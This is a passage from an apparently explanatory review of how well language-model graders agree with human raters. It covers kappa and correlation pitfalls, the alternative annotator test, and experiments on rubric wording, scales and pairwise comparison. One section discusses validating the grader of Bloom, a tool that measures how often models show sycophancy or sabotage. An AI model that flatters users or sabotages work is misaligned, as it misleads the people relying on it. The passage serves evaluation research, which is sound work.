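Badawi and colleagues conclude that the models' ratings of safety and relevance are unreliable and suggest that current models may lack the necessary expertise. The safety ratings may be unreliable partly because the chatbots were too similar on that criterion. The experts' average safety scores for the nine chatbots ranged only from 4.46 to 4.96, while those for guidance ranged from 3.07 to 4.51, so the same errors lower the safety coefficient more. The gap between the two criteria is smaller on individual replies. The correlations on safety are still too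 low to rely on, and none of these statistics shows whether the raters identified the few dangerous replies.

### When people and models have different pass marks

For criteria that a response either meets or fails, researchers can report agreement separately for passes and failures. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, did this for research plans written by language models. Each research goal had its own rubric of ten requirements. For each of 100 machine learning goals, three experts judged which requirements each of two plans met. One plan came from a model trained for the task and the other from the same model before that training. GPT-5-Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet graded the same plans.

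The models agreed with the majority of experts 89% to 98% of the time when the experts marked a requirement as violated, but only 22% to 49% of the time when they marked it as satisfied. The first figures alone are weak evidence of accuracy, because a grader that failed every requirement would confirm 100% of the violations. GPT-5 came fairly close to failing everything on the untrained model's plans, where the published rates imply that it failed about 82% of all requirements and that the experts saw a violation in only about a quarter of the ones it failed. Kappa for the three graders was between 0.10 and 0.25.

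Much of this disagreement probably comes from the experts and models applying different standards. The experts tended to pass a requirement if the plan addressed it, even imperfectly. The models had instructions to pass it only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific, well justified and cost-efficient. A strict grader can still be useful for comparing plans if it is equally strict with all of them, but its pass rate can't be used as an estimate of the experts' pass rate.

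The experts and models also said which of the two plans was better on each of five criteria. Here are GPT-5's results on three of them:

| Criterion | Agreement with the expert majority | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses requirements | 84% | 0.33 |
| Predicted outcomes | 79% | 0.41 |
| Clear to execute | 66% | 0.33 |

Goel and colleagues observe that agreement was higher on objective criteria, such as whether the plan addresses the requirements, than on subjective ones, such as whether it is clear to execute. The kappa values for GPT-5 don't support this. The experts preferred the trained model's plan on requirements in 77% of comparisons but were more evenly split on clarity, so a grader that usually favours that plan will often agree with them on requirements by chance. Claude 4 Sonnet agreed with the experts on requirements 78% of the time, but its kappa was −0.09.

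### What a single correlation leaves unknown

Many validations report much less. Anthropic's Bloom generates test conversations to measure how often a model shows a behaviour such as sycophancy or sabotage. A language model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. To validate it, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared eleven automated raters with these labels. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Spearman correlation, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 0.75.

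A correlation of 0.86 is good evidence that Opus 4.1 puts very different transcripts in the right order, but with only 40 transcripts, the approximate 95% interval is 0.72 to 0.93. The correlation is also probably somewhat too high, because it is the best of eleven and because the researchers, as they acknowledge, had refined the prompts by studying mistakes made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5.

The correlation also doesn't show whether scores are too high or too low overall, which matters because Bloom's main result is the share of transcripts scoring 7 or more. If Opus 4.1 scored a point too high throughout, every transcript that deserved a 6 would count as showing the behaviour. Gupta and colleagues partly address this by grouping scores as low (1 to 3), medium (4 to 6) and high (7 to 10). Opus 4.1 and the human labels agreed best at the two extremes, and the few cases where one was low and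 the other high had no common cause. This comparison is more relevant to Bloom's purpose than the correlation, but cases around 6 and 7, where a small bias would change the result, remain the least certain.

The 40 transcripts covered 12 behaviours, with three or four transcripts for each. If some behaviours were usually present and others usually absent, a rater could achieve much of its correlation just by knowing which behaviour it was scoring, as in the earlier example of pooled criteria. There are too few transcripts per behaviour to rule this out. There is also no figure for how closely two people would have agreed, so it is unclear whether 0.86 is below or above human performance.

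### Human-human agreement as a standard

Studies usually judge a model's agreement with human annotators against the annotators' agreement with each other, because it indicates how much agreement to expect. For example, a kappa of 0.5 between a model and an annotator is disappointing if two annotators reach 0.9 with each other, but it is as much as one can reasonably expect if they reach only 0.5.

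The study of unmet medical need lets us compare the model's distance from the experts with the experts' distance from each other. Before the two experts reconciled their scores, they gave the same score in 326 of 440 cases (74%) and were within one point in 95%. Their scores differed by an average of 0.31 points. The model's scores differed from the reconciled scores by an average of 0.94 points across all eleven criteria, three times as much. Even on duration, its best criterion, the average difference was 0.48 points. The experts' average combines all the criteria, so we can't tell from it whether disease modification was also difficult for people.

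Han and colleagues' *Judge's Verdict* sets a pass mark one standard deviation below the typical kappa between annotators. This is more informative than a fixed threshold because it adjusts for the difficulty of the task. But three annotators give only three values for estimating the standard deviation, so a different three could move the pass mark considerably. The rule is also more lenient when agreement between annotators varies more.

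Researchers often compare the model with the average of several annotators, and then compare the result with the agreement between two individuals. This favours the model. Suppose that true quality has a variance of 1 and that each annotator adds independent errors, also with a variance of 1. The expected correlations are:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| One annotator with another | 0.50 |
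| One annotator with the average of two others | 0.58 |
| A model as error-prone as an annotator, with the average of three annotators | 0.61 |
| One annotator with the average of all three, including their own score | 0.82 |
| A model with no errors, with the average of three annotators | 0.87 |

If two people's scores correlate at 0.50, a model exactly as error-prone as they are correlates at 0.61 with the average of three people's scores. The model seems more accurate only because averaging removes some of the human errors. Including an annotator's own score in the average biases the comparison in the annotator's favor, raising their correlation with it to 0.82 partly because their score is being compared with itself. A fair comparison measures the model and the annotator against the same average of other people's scores.

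A model can also legitimately come closer to the consensus than any annotator does, by making fewer errors. But the calculation assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. If they all misread a criterion in the same way, the consensus contains the mistake, and a model that applies the criterion correctly will look worse than one that repeats the mistake.

### The alternative annotator test

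Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built a formal procedure around this fair comparison. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 responses. For numerical scores it works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator, $j$. For each response, measure how far the model's score is from the remaining annotators' scores, using the root mean squared distance. Do the same for annotator $j$'s score.
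2. Calculate $\rho_j^f$, the share of responses on which the model is at least as close to the others as annotator $j$ is, and $\rho_j^h$, the share on which annotator $j$ is at least as close as the model. Ties count towards both.
3. Test whether $\rho_j^h - \rho_j^f$ is smaller than a margin $\varepsilon$, using a one-sided paired t-test on the individual responses.
4. Repeat this for every annotator and correct the p-values with the Benjamini-Yekutieli method.
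5. Work out the winning rate, the share of annotators for whom the corrected test is significant. The model passes if it is at least one half.

Suppose three annotators give a response 3, 4 and 5, and the model gives it a 4. Leaving out the first annotator leaves scores of 4 and 5. The model's score is 0.71 away from these and the first annotator's is 1.58 away, so the model wins. It wins against the third annotator by the same distances and ties with the second.

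Now suppose that over 100 responses the model is closer than one annotator on 30, further away on 32 and tied on 38. Then $\rho_j^f$ is 0.68 and $\rho_j^h$ is 0.70. With a margin of 0.2, t is

$$t = \frac{0.02 - 0.20}{0.79/\sqrt{100}} = -2.28,$$

and p is about 0.01 before the correction. The model beats this annotator in the test's terms despite being further from the others slightly more often. The margin allows for this because human scoring costs more. The procedure thus resembles one half of an equivalence test.

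Calderon and colleagues set the margin at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts are the most expensive to replace. These margins deserve scrutiny, since the largest allowance applies to the annotators whose judgment is presumably worth the most.

To compare models, they average $\rho_j^f$ over the annotators and call the result the average advantage probability. They prove that a model that always predicts the mean of all the annotators' scores has an advantage probability of 1. The reason is simple. The closest possible score to the remaining annotators is their own mean, $\bar h_{-j}$. With $m$ annotators, the mean of everyone, $\bar h$, satisfies

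$$\bar h - \bar h_{-j} = \frac{h_j - \bar h_{-j}}{m},$$

so it is $m$ times closer to that point than annotator $j$ is. A perfect predictor of the consensus therefore wins or ties against every annotator on every response, however well or badly the annotators agree.

### Results by criterion

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. One was SummEval, in which three experts rated summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. With instructions but no examples in the prompt, none of the six models passed on the four criteria combined. When each criterion was tested separately, most of the models passed on coherence and relevance but failed on consistency and fluency. A researcher who saw only the combined result would have hired people to rate all four criteria. Much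 stronger models have since replaced these six, so the results are better evidence of how criteria differ than of what a current model can do.

Results in the other datasets were just as uneven across criteria. In ratings of photographs of skin lesions, every model tested passed the colour criteria, such as the number of colours, but the models struggled with the shape criteria, such as asymmetry. In ratings of emotional support for LGBTQ+ teenagers, all the models did well on sensitivity but failed on four of the other nine criteria.

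On SummEval, Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the experts, at 0.12, but the highest average advantage probability, at 0.62. GPT-4o had the highest correlation, at 0.54, but an advantage probability of only 0.48. Calderon and colleagues attribute this mismatch partly to lopsided scores, and propose a modified procedure for such data. Suppose all three experts give 85 of 100 summaries a 5. A model that always gives a 5 ties with every expert on those 85, and each tie counts in its favour. A more discerning but slightly harsher model that gives them a 4 loses on all 85. The advantage probability then shares AC1's weakness of rewarding a model for giving the usual score.

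Poor calibration caused some of the failures on SummEval. When the prompt included four scored examples, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro had average winning rates of 0.77 and 0.59 in repeated samples of 100 items. The examples probably helped by bringing the models' distribution of scores closer to the experts'.

Disagreement among annotators affects this test differently from a simple comparison of kappas. Calderon and colleagues found in simulations that a model is less likely to pass when the annotators are inconsistent, because it is then hard to establish whether the model or an annotator is closer to the other annotators. They consider this useful, since a failure can alert researchers to unclear guidelines or unsuitable annotators. With enough responses, however, a model that predicts the consensus will still beat inconsistent annotators, and the test doesn't measure whether their consensus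 was worth predicting.

### Causes and transfer

Paired scores can show where human and model ratings disagree without showing why. In the study of unmet medical need, GPT-4o scored the adverse events of treatment far too high. Sharp and colleagues suggest that it may have scored the harm done by the disease instead. This is plausible, but a model that exaggerated the side effects of drugs would produce the same scores. Rewording that criterion and scoring the diseases again would help distinguish the two explanations. The strict grading of research plans is ambiguous in the same way, because the models and the experts applied different standards, so the difference in scores could come from the raters or from the standards. Aldalou and colleagues converted articles to plain text, which may have removed information that human reviewers could read in figures and tables. That would lower agreement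 for reasons unrelated to judgment.

The results also apply only to responses like those in the sample. Sharp and colleagues chose 40 diseases that covered the full range of each criterion, which raises the correlation. Many were familiar diseases, such as stroke, asthma and breast cancer, which appear often in a model's training data. Most of the other 22,661 are more obscure. The model sometimes scored only part of a long name, for example treating "epilepsy-microcephaly-skeletal dysplasia syndrome" as ordinary epilepsy. Gupta and colleagues also took their transcripts from across the range of scores, so the correlation could be lower in a test where most transcripts score 1 or 2.

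More than 1,000 of the 1,423 medical education articles came from a single dataset, so the measured biases may partly reflect how one team applied the rubric. A model that agrees with that team's scores could still disagree with another team's.

Scores that researchers used to refine the prompt provide even weaker evidence. The study of unmet medical need used 30 of its 40 diseases to refine its prompts, with about seven rounds of revision per prompt, and the published correlations and p-values combine those 30 with the ten held-out diseases. On three criteria, the bias changed direction between the two groups. On regulatory barriers, for instance, the model scored 0.6 points higher than the experts on the first 30 diseases and 0.4 points lower on the other ten. Ten diseases are too few to establish how the model's scores compare with the experts'. If the correlation for mortality were 0.85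 on those ten alone, its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.97.

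## Experiments that change the rubric, the scale or the response

A validation study measures how much people and a model disagree, while an experiment can show which feature of the rating task causes the disagreement. The researcher changes one feature, such as the wording of a criterion, keeps everything else the same, and has the model score the responses again. Any shift in scores larger than the model's usual variation between runs must then come from that feature.

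Experimenters also have to measure the variation between runs, since a model may change some scores even when the prompt stays the same. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) does this well, using the agreement between two identical runs as a baseline. The experiment reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels but kept their descriptions, so that a response deserving the top description got the lowest number. The researchers then converted the scores back and compared them with the original ones. Agreement was no higher than the baseline in any of the 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and no model was fully immune to the reversal. The numbers therefore affected the scores, although the descriptions alone should have determined them.

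### Scoring criteria together or separately

Huynh and colleagues changed the prompts of two automated raters, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, and compared the results with existing human scores. The first dataset contained essays from three school writing tasks, one persuasive and two based on a reading passage. One group of people had scored the essays overall, and another had scored them by criterion. The second dataset had 50 instructions with five chatbot responses each. Three experts had given every response an overall score from 1 to 5 and answered yes-or-no questions about whether it met each part of the instruction.

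For the criterion scores, the models received one of three prompts. The "together" prompt asked for all the scores in one request, and the "separate" prompt made one request per criterion. The "edited" prompt also made separate requests, but added background from the human graders' guidelines and three scored examples. Huynh and colleagues used Kendall's tau to measure agreement on order. To test whether prompts differed, they resampled the data 1,000 times and checked whether the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero. They used a wider interval when comparing three prompts.

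| Task and criterion | GPT-4o: together | GPT-4o: separate | GPT-4o: edited | Llama: together | Llama: separate | Llama: edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive: ideas | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive: organisation | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Persuasive: word choice | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Persuasive: sentence fluency | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
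| Persuasive: conventions | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Passage 1: content | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Passage 1: keeping to the task | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Passage 1: language | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Passage 1: narrativity | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Passage 2: content | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
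| Passage 2: keeping to the task | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.67 |
| Passage 2: language | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Passage 2: narrativity | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

GPT-4o agreed significantly better with people under the edited prompt than under the separate one on all 13 criteria, by 0.05 on average. For Llama, the average difference was close to zero, with significantly better agreement on two criteria and significantly worse agreement on three. The edited prompt added both background and examples, so we can't tell which helped GPT-4o.

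Huynh and colleagues also report that rating criteria in separate requests usually works better than rating them together in one. They attribute this to confirmation bias, in which an early low score leads to more low scores. Separate requests did work better for Llama, which improved significantly on 11 criteria and did significantly worse on none. GPT-4o's results were mixed, as it did significantly better with separate requests on six criteria and with a single request on four.

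Three of those four were content or keeping to the task, which came first in the lists for the passage-based essays. GPT-4o may therefore have paid most attention to the start of the list. Language, third in the list, had the lowest agreement even when the model scored it alone, so this must be partly because language is harder to judge. Shuffling the criteria would separate the effect of their order from that of their difficulty.

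### Criterion scores against an overall score

The comparison between overall and criterion scores is less well controlled. On the persuasive essays, GPT-4o's tau for the overall score was 0.44, below most of its criterion results, while on the passage-based essays it was 0.70 and 0.63, above most of them. Huynh and colleagues suggest that criteria help when the overall rubric is complicated. But different people gave the two kinds of human score, and for the persuasive essays the overall graders had to ignore spelling and grammar, which the criterion graders scored under "conventions".

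This problem does not arise in the instruction-following data, because the same three experts gave both kinds of score. Here the overall score did better. With no examples, GPT-4o's tau was 0.54 for the overall score, 0.46 for separate yes-or-no questions and 0.17 for questions asked together. Llama's values were 0.47, 0.45 and 0.17. When asked all the questions together, the models answered "yes" to nearly all of them.

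Tied human answers can also lower tau, and yes-or-no answers tie far more often than scores from 1 to 5. If people answer "yes" for 80% of items, a model that scores every "yes" item above every "no" item, with no ties of its own, gets a tau of only 0.57. The safest comparisons are therefore between prompts for the same criterion, because they use the same set of human scores.

Huynh and colleagues used Pareto dominance to compare a set of criterion scores with an overall score. One essay counts as better than another only if it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one. This avoids having to weight the criteria, but it leaves many pairs of essays unranked. On the persuasive essays, tau was at most 0.40 between GPT-4o's criterion scores and the human overall scores, and at least 0.54 between GPT-4o's overall scores and the human criterion scores.

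Huynh and colleagues conclude that the dominance rule lowers agreement, but both comparisons use the rule, so it must affect the model's scores more. This is probably because people gave whole numbers, while each model score was an average of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. When two essays tie at 4 on ideas, the one that is better on every other criterion still dominates. But if the model gives that essay 4.01 and the other 4.02, neither dominates. Rounding the model's scores first would show how much this matters.

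GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with its criterion scores at 0.75 to 0.88, while the two groups of human graders agreed at 0.59 to 0.68. Huynh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model has a consistent understanding of essay quality. A halo effect would produce the same result, since a model that scores every criterion from one general impression will give criterion scores close to its overall score.

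### The range of the scale

Li and colleagues had twelve graduate students and six models score the same 150 items, drawn equally from six benchmarks, on each of three scales (0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100). Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment tested the range of the numbers, not how many levels a rater could choose from.

The absolute-agreement intraclass correlation between the average human score and the average model score was 0.853 on the 0-5 scale, 0.840 on 0-100 and 0.805 on 0-10. Pooling six benchmarks inflates these values, much as pooling criteria does. When the coefficient is calculated separately for each benchmark and then averaged, the values fall to 0.72, 0.69 and 0.67, but the ranking of the three scales stays the same.

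The 0-5 scale did best on four benchmarks, but 0-100 did better on sentence similarity (0.93 against 0.91) and 0-10 did better on open-ended chatbot answers (0.57 against 0.52). Two of the six models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral 7B, did best on 0-100, and Llama 3.3 tied. Each benchmark had only 25 items and the differences have no confidence intervals, so these exceptions and the small overall lead of 0-5 over 0-100 may be due to chance.

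The weak result for 0-10 may come from the human annotators. The models agreed with each other slightly better on 0-10 than on the other scales, while the annotators agreed least on it. Most of that drop was among the six men, whose reliability fell from 0.90 on 0-5 to 0.84 on 0-10, while the women's stayed at 0.93. With only six men, one or two who used the 0-10 scale unusually could have caused the drop in their reliability.

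A stronger finding is that a model's scores on different scales aren't interchangeable. On sentence similarity and toxicity, the models' scores agreed almost perfectly across the three scales once converted to the same range. But on open-ended chatbot answers, the average agreement coefficient was 0.74, and Mistral 7B's was 0.48. Validating a model on a 0-5 scale therefore doesn't show that its scores are valid on a 0-100 scale. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading written legal answers, also cites studies in which finer sets of labels lowered agreement.

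### Order, labels and reference answers

Smaller changes to a rubric can also alter many scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed a rubric's levels from 5 down to 1 or in random order, and replaced the numbers with letter grades or Roman numerals. Five models scored four sets of chatbot responses. Here are the results for the strongest and weakest of three of these models on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses with human scores:

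| Change to the rubric | GPT-4o: scores changed | GPT-4o: correlation with people | Qwen3-8B: scores changed | Qwen3-8B: correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.57 | | 0.51 |
| Levels from 5 to 1 | 24% | 0.58 | 46% | 0.52 |
| Levels in random order | 23% | 0.59 | 35% | 0.48 |
| Letter grades | 18% | 0.56 | 31% | 0.48 |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 0.58 | 33% | 0.48 |

Listing the levels from 5 to 1 changed nearly half of Qwen3-8B's scores, but their Spearman correlation with human scores rose slightly. Either some scores moved closer to the human ones and others further away, or many moved in the same direction, which would hardly affect a correlation. An unstable score isn't necessarily less accurate. The researchers set the models to be as repeatable as possible but didn't run the original prompt a second time, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation.

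Li, Dou and colleagues recommend unconventional formats, such as descending levels or letter grades, and advise against random order, but their results give this advice little support. Descending levels raised GPT-4o's correlation with the reference scores on the two datasets scored by humans but lowered it on the two scored by GPT-4.1. Random order, which they say generally harms every model, raised GPT-4o's correlation on three of the four datasets.

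Reference answers had a larger and more consistent effect. When the prompt included an example answer that had earned a score from 1 to 4, several models gave other responses scores close to the example's. An example with the full score of 5 changed 35% to 49% of scores, but produced the highest or nearly the highest correlations with human scores. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam grading, also found that the official answer was by far the most useful part of the rubric. Small models gave the same scores as expensive ones when they had the rubric, but without it scores rose and the models agreed less. Unlike most exam questions, however, a criterion such as empathy seldom has an official answer.

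### Five ways to use a rubric

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five grading methods:

- *Single rubric.* The model receives the human graders' rubric and gives a score in one step.
- *Metaprompting.* A model first rewrites the rubric in more detail.
- *List of items.* The model checks each required item separately, and the total is the score.
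- *Criteria decomposition.* A model splits the rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and an algorithm chooses their weights.
- *Prompt optimisation.* A program called DSPy searches for the prompt with the smallest error on artificial examples.

The four test sets were school essays, responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers to biology questions (BioTAQ) and records of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The list of items and the decomposition were alternatives, so each applied to only two of them. These are GPT-4.1's average errors compared with expert scores, as a share of the scale's range:

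| Method | Essays | HarmBench | BioTAQ | TwistDNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | | | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | | |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was usually best or close to it, and Dev and colleagues recommend it as the default. The list of items helped all three smaller models on BioTAQ, where some questions had more than 20 items to check. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models have trouble handling many requirements at once.

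Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. With metaprompting on HarmBench, four of the five models had an error of 0.436 or 0.437. With prompt optimisation on TwistDNA, four had an error of exactly 0.188. Different models rarely make the same errors by chance, so the new prompts may have led them to give nearly every response the same score. These results show that automatic rewriting can fail badly, but they don't show that a careful, more detailed rubric would fail too.

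The poor result for criteria decomposition also supports a narrow conclusion. The experts gave only overall scores, so the experiment could test whether a weighted sum of subcriteria reproduced an overall judgment, but not whether the model judged each subcriterion well. On HarmBench, where the score was the number of people (out of three) who thought the response harmful, a weighted sum may have given scores above zero to responses that everyone considered harmless.

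### Damaging one quality

*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes interference between criteria as structurally inevitable and predicts more of it when a rubric has more criteria. The observational evidence is less clear, partly because good responses are often good in several ways. Sunkavalli decided in advance that models would count as having more halo than people if their average exceeded the human average by 0.10. The models' average passed that threshold by only 0.016, and only five of the twelve models passed it individually. He considers comparisons of halo values between studies uninterpretable.

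An experiment can test for a halo effect more directly by damaging one quality and leaving the others alone. Suppose a researcher changes one correct dose to a wrong one in each of 50 replies from a health chatbot. Annotators' scores fall by an average of 1.5 points for accuracy and 0.1 for empathy, while a model's fall by 1.2 and 0.7. The model's accuracy scores reflect the error, but its empathy scores also fall by 0.6 points more than the annotators' do. Annotators have to score the damaged replies too, because damage to one quality can legitimately affect another.

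In an early experiment of this kind, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2024, *DHP Benchmark*) damaged 100 texts from each of six datasets with typing errors, grammatical mistakes, invented names, shuffled sentences and other faults. A model scored the original and damaged versions separately on each criterion, and a one-sided signed-rank test checked whether the scores fell. Ten experts had voted on which criterion each fault should affect most. Wang and colleagues combined the p-values for the criteria twice, once with equal weights and once weighted by these votes. A good result with equal weights but a poor one with the experts' weights meant that the model had detected the fault but lowered the wrong score. Wang and colleagues call this "metric misunderstanding" and found it when Llama 3 8B rated translations.

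The comparison is flawed because the printed formula for the unweighted version omits a factor for the number of criteria, so two p-values of 0.10 combine to 0.05. With two criteria, as in the translation task, this adds 0.23 to a model's unweighted result, on a scale where 1 marks significance, even if the model doesn't confuse the criteria. The gap for Llama 3 8B was substantial, so the omission may not account for all of it.

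A more serious limitation is that the test checks whether the right score falls, but not whether the others stay the same. The model in the dosage example would pass easily because its accuracy scores fell. A test for confused criteria also has to measure how many points the other scores fall, because with enough texts even a tiny fall is statistically significant.

### When several scores are defensible

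Annotators sometimes disagree because more than one score is reasonable. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's tau with the average human score was 0.79 on responses that all three experts gave the same overall score, but 0.22 on responses that all three scored differently. The comparison is observational, and responses that everyone agrees on are probably easier to score. It still raises the question of what a rater should do when either of two scores would be fair.

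*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) shows that forcing raters to choose one answer can create or hide disagreement. Suppose 40% of people consider a comment toxic, 30% consider it not toxic, and 30% think either answer is defensible. If everyone in the last group picks "not toxic", 40% of the human answers are "toxic". If a model's judgments split the same way but it picks "toxic" whenever both answers are defensible, 70% of its answers are "toxic". The two rates differ by 30 points even though the underlying judgments are the same.

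Raters can instead select every answer they find reasonable, which gives what Guerdan and colleagues call a response set. In the example, "toxic" would then be in 70% of the response sets for both people and the model. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices can't reveal the response sets unless the task has an option for every combination, such as a clearly defined "maybe".

The researchers tested eight models on 11 rating tasks, asking each for both forced choices and response sets. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh when judged by forced choices. When judged by response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter out matched human decisions 30% less well than Mistral's did.

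Guerdan and colleagues calculated the human response sets in this comparison because the datasets contained only forced choices. They assumed that a given share of the people who chose the negative answer also found the positive one reasonable, and varied this share over the range they had measured in the models. On the fluency of summaries, the models' shares ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The results show that forced choices can put models in the wrong order, but not how often this happens with real annotators.

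For existing forced-choice data, they recommend collecting both kinds of answer on a small subset. In their simulations, 100 items were enough to choose models almost as well as with complete response sets. For a new rubric, the simplest remedy is to tell both human and model raters what to do when two levels could apply.

### Comparing two responses instead of scoring each

Another option is to drop scores and ask which of two responses is better. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a client interview. The researchers varied the instructions to Claude Opus 4.6 to produce responses at three levels of quality. Practising attorneys then gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 pairwise comparisons.

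The comparisons recovered the intended order much better than the rubric scores did, with an average Spearman correlation of 0.908 versus 0.150, and took less than half the time. The pattern was the same for automated rating, which *SoK* reports was done by GPT-5.4.

The gap is smaller for individual judgments. A single comparison favoured the response with the higher intended quality 67% of the time, compared with 54% for rubric scores. Each task had about 51 comparisons, or 17 for each pair of levels if they were evenly spread. The majority of 17 independent judgments would be right about 93% of the time if each were right 67% of the time, but only about 64% of the time if each were right 54% of the time. With only three levels to rank, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation for that task from 1 to 0.5.

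The intended order also doesn't measure quality directly. An attorney with more than 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, but they may have been mainly in style or judgment. The rubrics awarded points for specific elements and subtracted them for specific faults, so if the weaker responses contained the same elements, the attorneys may have applied the rubric correctly and still given similar scores. Yang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the rubrics and quality levels they used.

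*SoK* mentions a contrary result on US exams, where automated pairwise comparisons using the rubric did no better than ordinary rubric scores. Pairwise comparisons also show only which response is better, not whether either is good enough to use.

### Conflicting results and newer models

The experiments conflict most clearly on whether splitting a rubric into criteria helps. Giving each criterion its own request usually helped Llama 3.1 in Huynh and colleagues' essay experiment, but splitting the rubric made results worse in RAND's. Huynh and colleagues compared each criterion score with a human score for the same criterion, while RAND tried to rebuild an overall score. Separate requests are therefore reasonable when the criterion scores themselves matter, but there is little reason to expect their sum to match an overall human judgment.

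Adding detail to the prompt also had opposite effects in different experiments. The added material that helped GPT-4o came from human graders' guidelines and scored essays, whereas a model wrote the material added in RAND's experiment. This difference may explain the opposite effects, but no experiment here varied only the source of the material.

Most of these models are old. Huynh and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, RAND's newest model was GPT-4.1, and Guerdan and colleagues included GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gain of 0.05 from an edited prompt, or the share of scores that change when the levels are reversed, could be quite different for a model released in late 2026. Larger models were usually more stable in the experiment on order and labels, so newer ones may be too. But reversing the numbers still affected every model in the November 2026 test.

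Findings that depend on people or arithmetic should last longer. A better model won't change how annotators choose between two defensible scores, or how many pairs of essays the dominance rule leaves undecided. The evidence on halo effects is less secure. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested models as recent as GPT-5.6, but it used one request per criterion as its main method because of earlier research on people and older models. Researchers can check whether separate requests still help by scoring 100 of their own responses three times, twice with the whole rubric in one request and once with one request per criterion, and comparing each set with the human scores.

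## Simulations of relying on model scores after a validation

After validating an automated rater on a small sample, researchers often let it score everything else and run ordinary tests on its scores, for example to compare the quality of two chatbots' answers. Simulations can show how often this leads to a false conclusion, because researchers decide whether a real difference exists when they generate the data. Averaging ordinal scores can mislead even when people give all of them, and a biased automated rater adds another problem.

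### Averages of ordered scores

In *Five-Point Likert Items*, De Winter and Dodou (2010) compared the t-test with the Mann-Whitney test on independent samples. They defined 14 distributions of scores from 1 to 5, some nearly flat, some concentrated at one end and some split between both ends. They drew 10,000 pairs of samples for each combination of distributions, with between 5 and 200 scores per sample.

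The Mann-Whitney test and the t-test usually had similar power. In the exceptions, Mann-Whitney had more power when distributions were skewed or peaked, and the t-test had more when scores were split between the two ends of the scale. In one comparison with 200 scores per sample, Mann-Whitney detected the difference 91% of the time and the t-test 29%. The averages were close (3.70 and 3.54), but the probability of superiority was 0.59.

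When both samples came from the same distribution, the false positive rates of both tests were nearly always close to 5% and never exceeded 8%. De Winter and Dodou conclude that researchers who use Likert items don't have to worry about finding a difference that doesn't exist.

In *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, Liddell and Kruschke (2018) surveyed articles in three psychology journals (68 articles, according to the workshop notes *Ordinal Models*) and found that every article that analysed ordinal data treated the scores as ordinary numbers. They show that this can produce false alarms, missed differences and reversals, in which the group with the lower true mean gets the higher average score.

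These errors arise when groups differ in spread. Suppose that quality lies on a hidden scale, as in the Skewed Score model, and that raters give a 1 below 1.5, a 2 from 1.5 to 2.5 and so on, with a 5 above 4.5. In this invented example, four chatbots have normally distributed quality:

| Chatbot | Hidden mean | Hidden standard deviation | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 4.00 | 0.5 | 4.00 |
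| Q | 4.00 | 2 | 3.67 |
| R | 4.30 | 2 | 3.85 |
| S | 4.56 | 2 | 4.00 |

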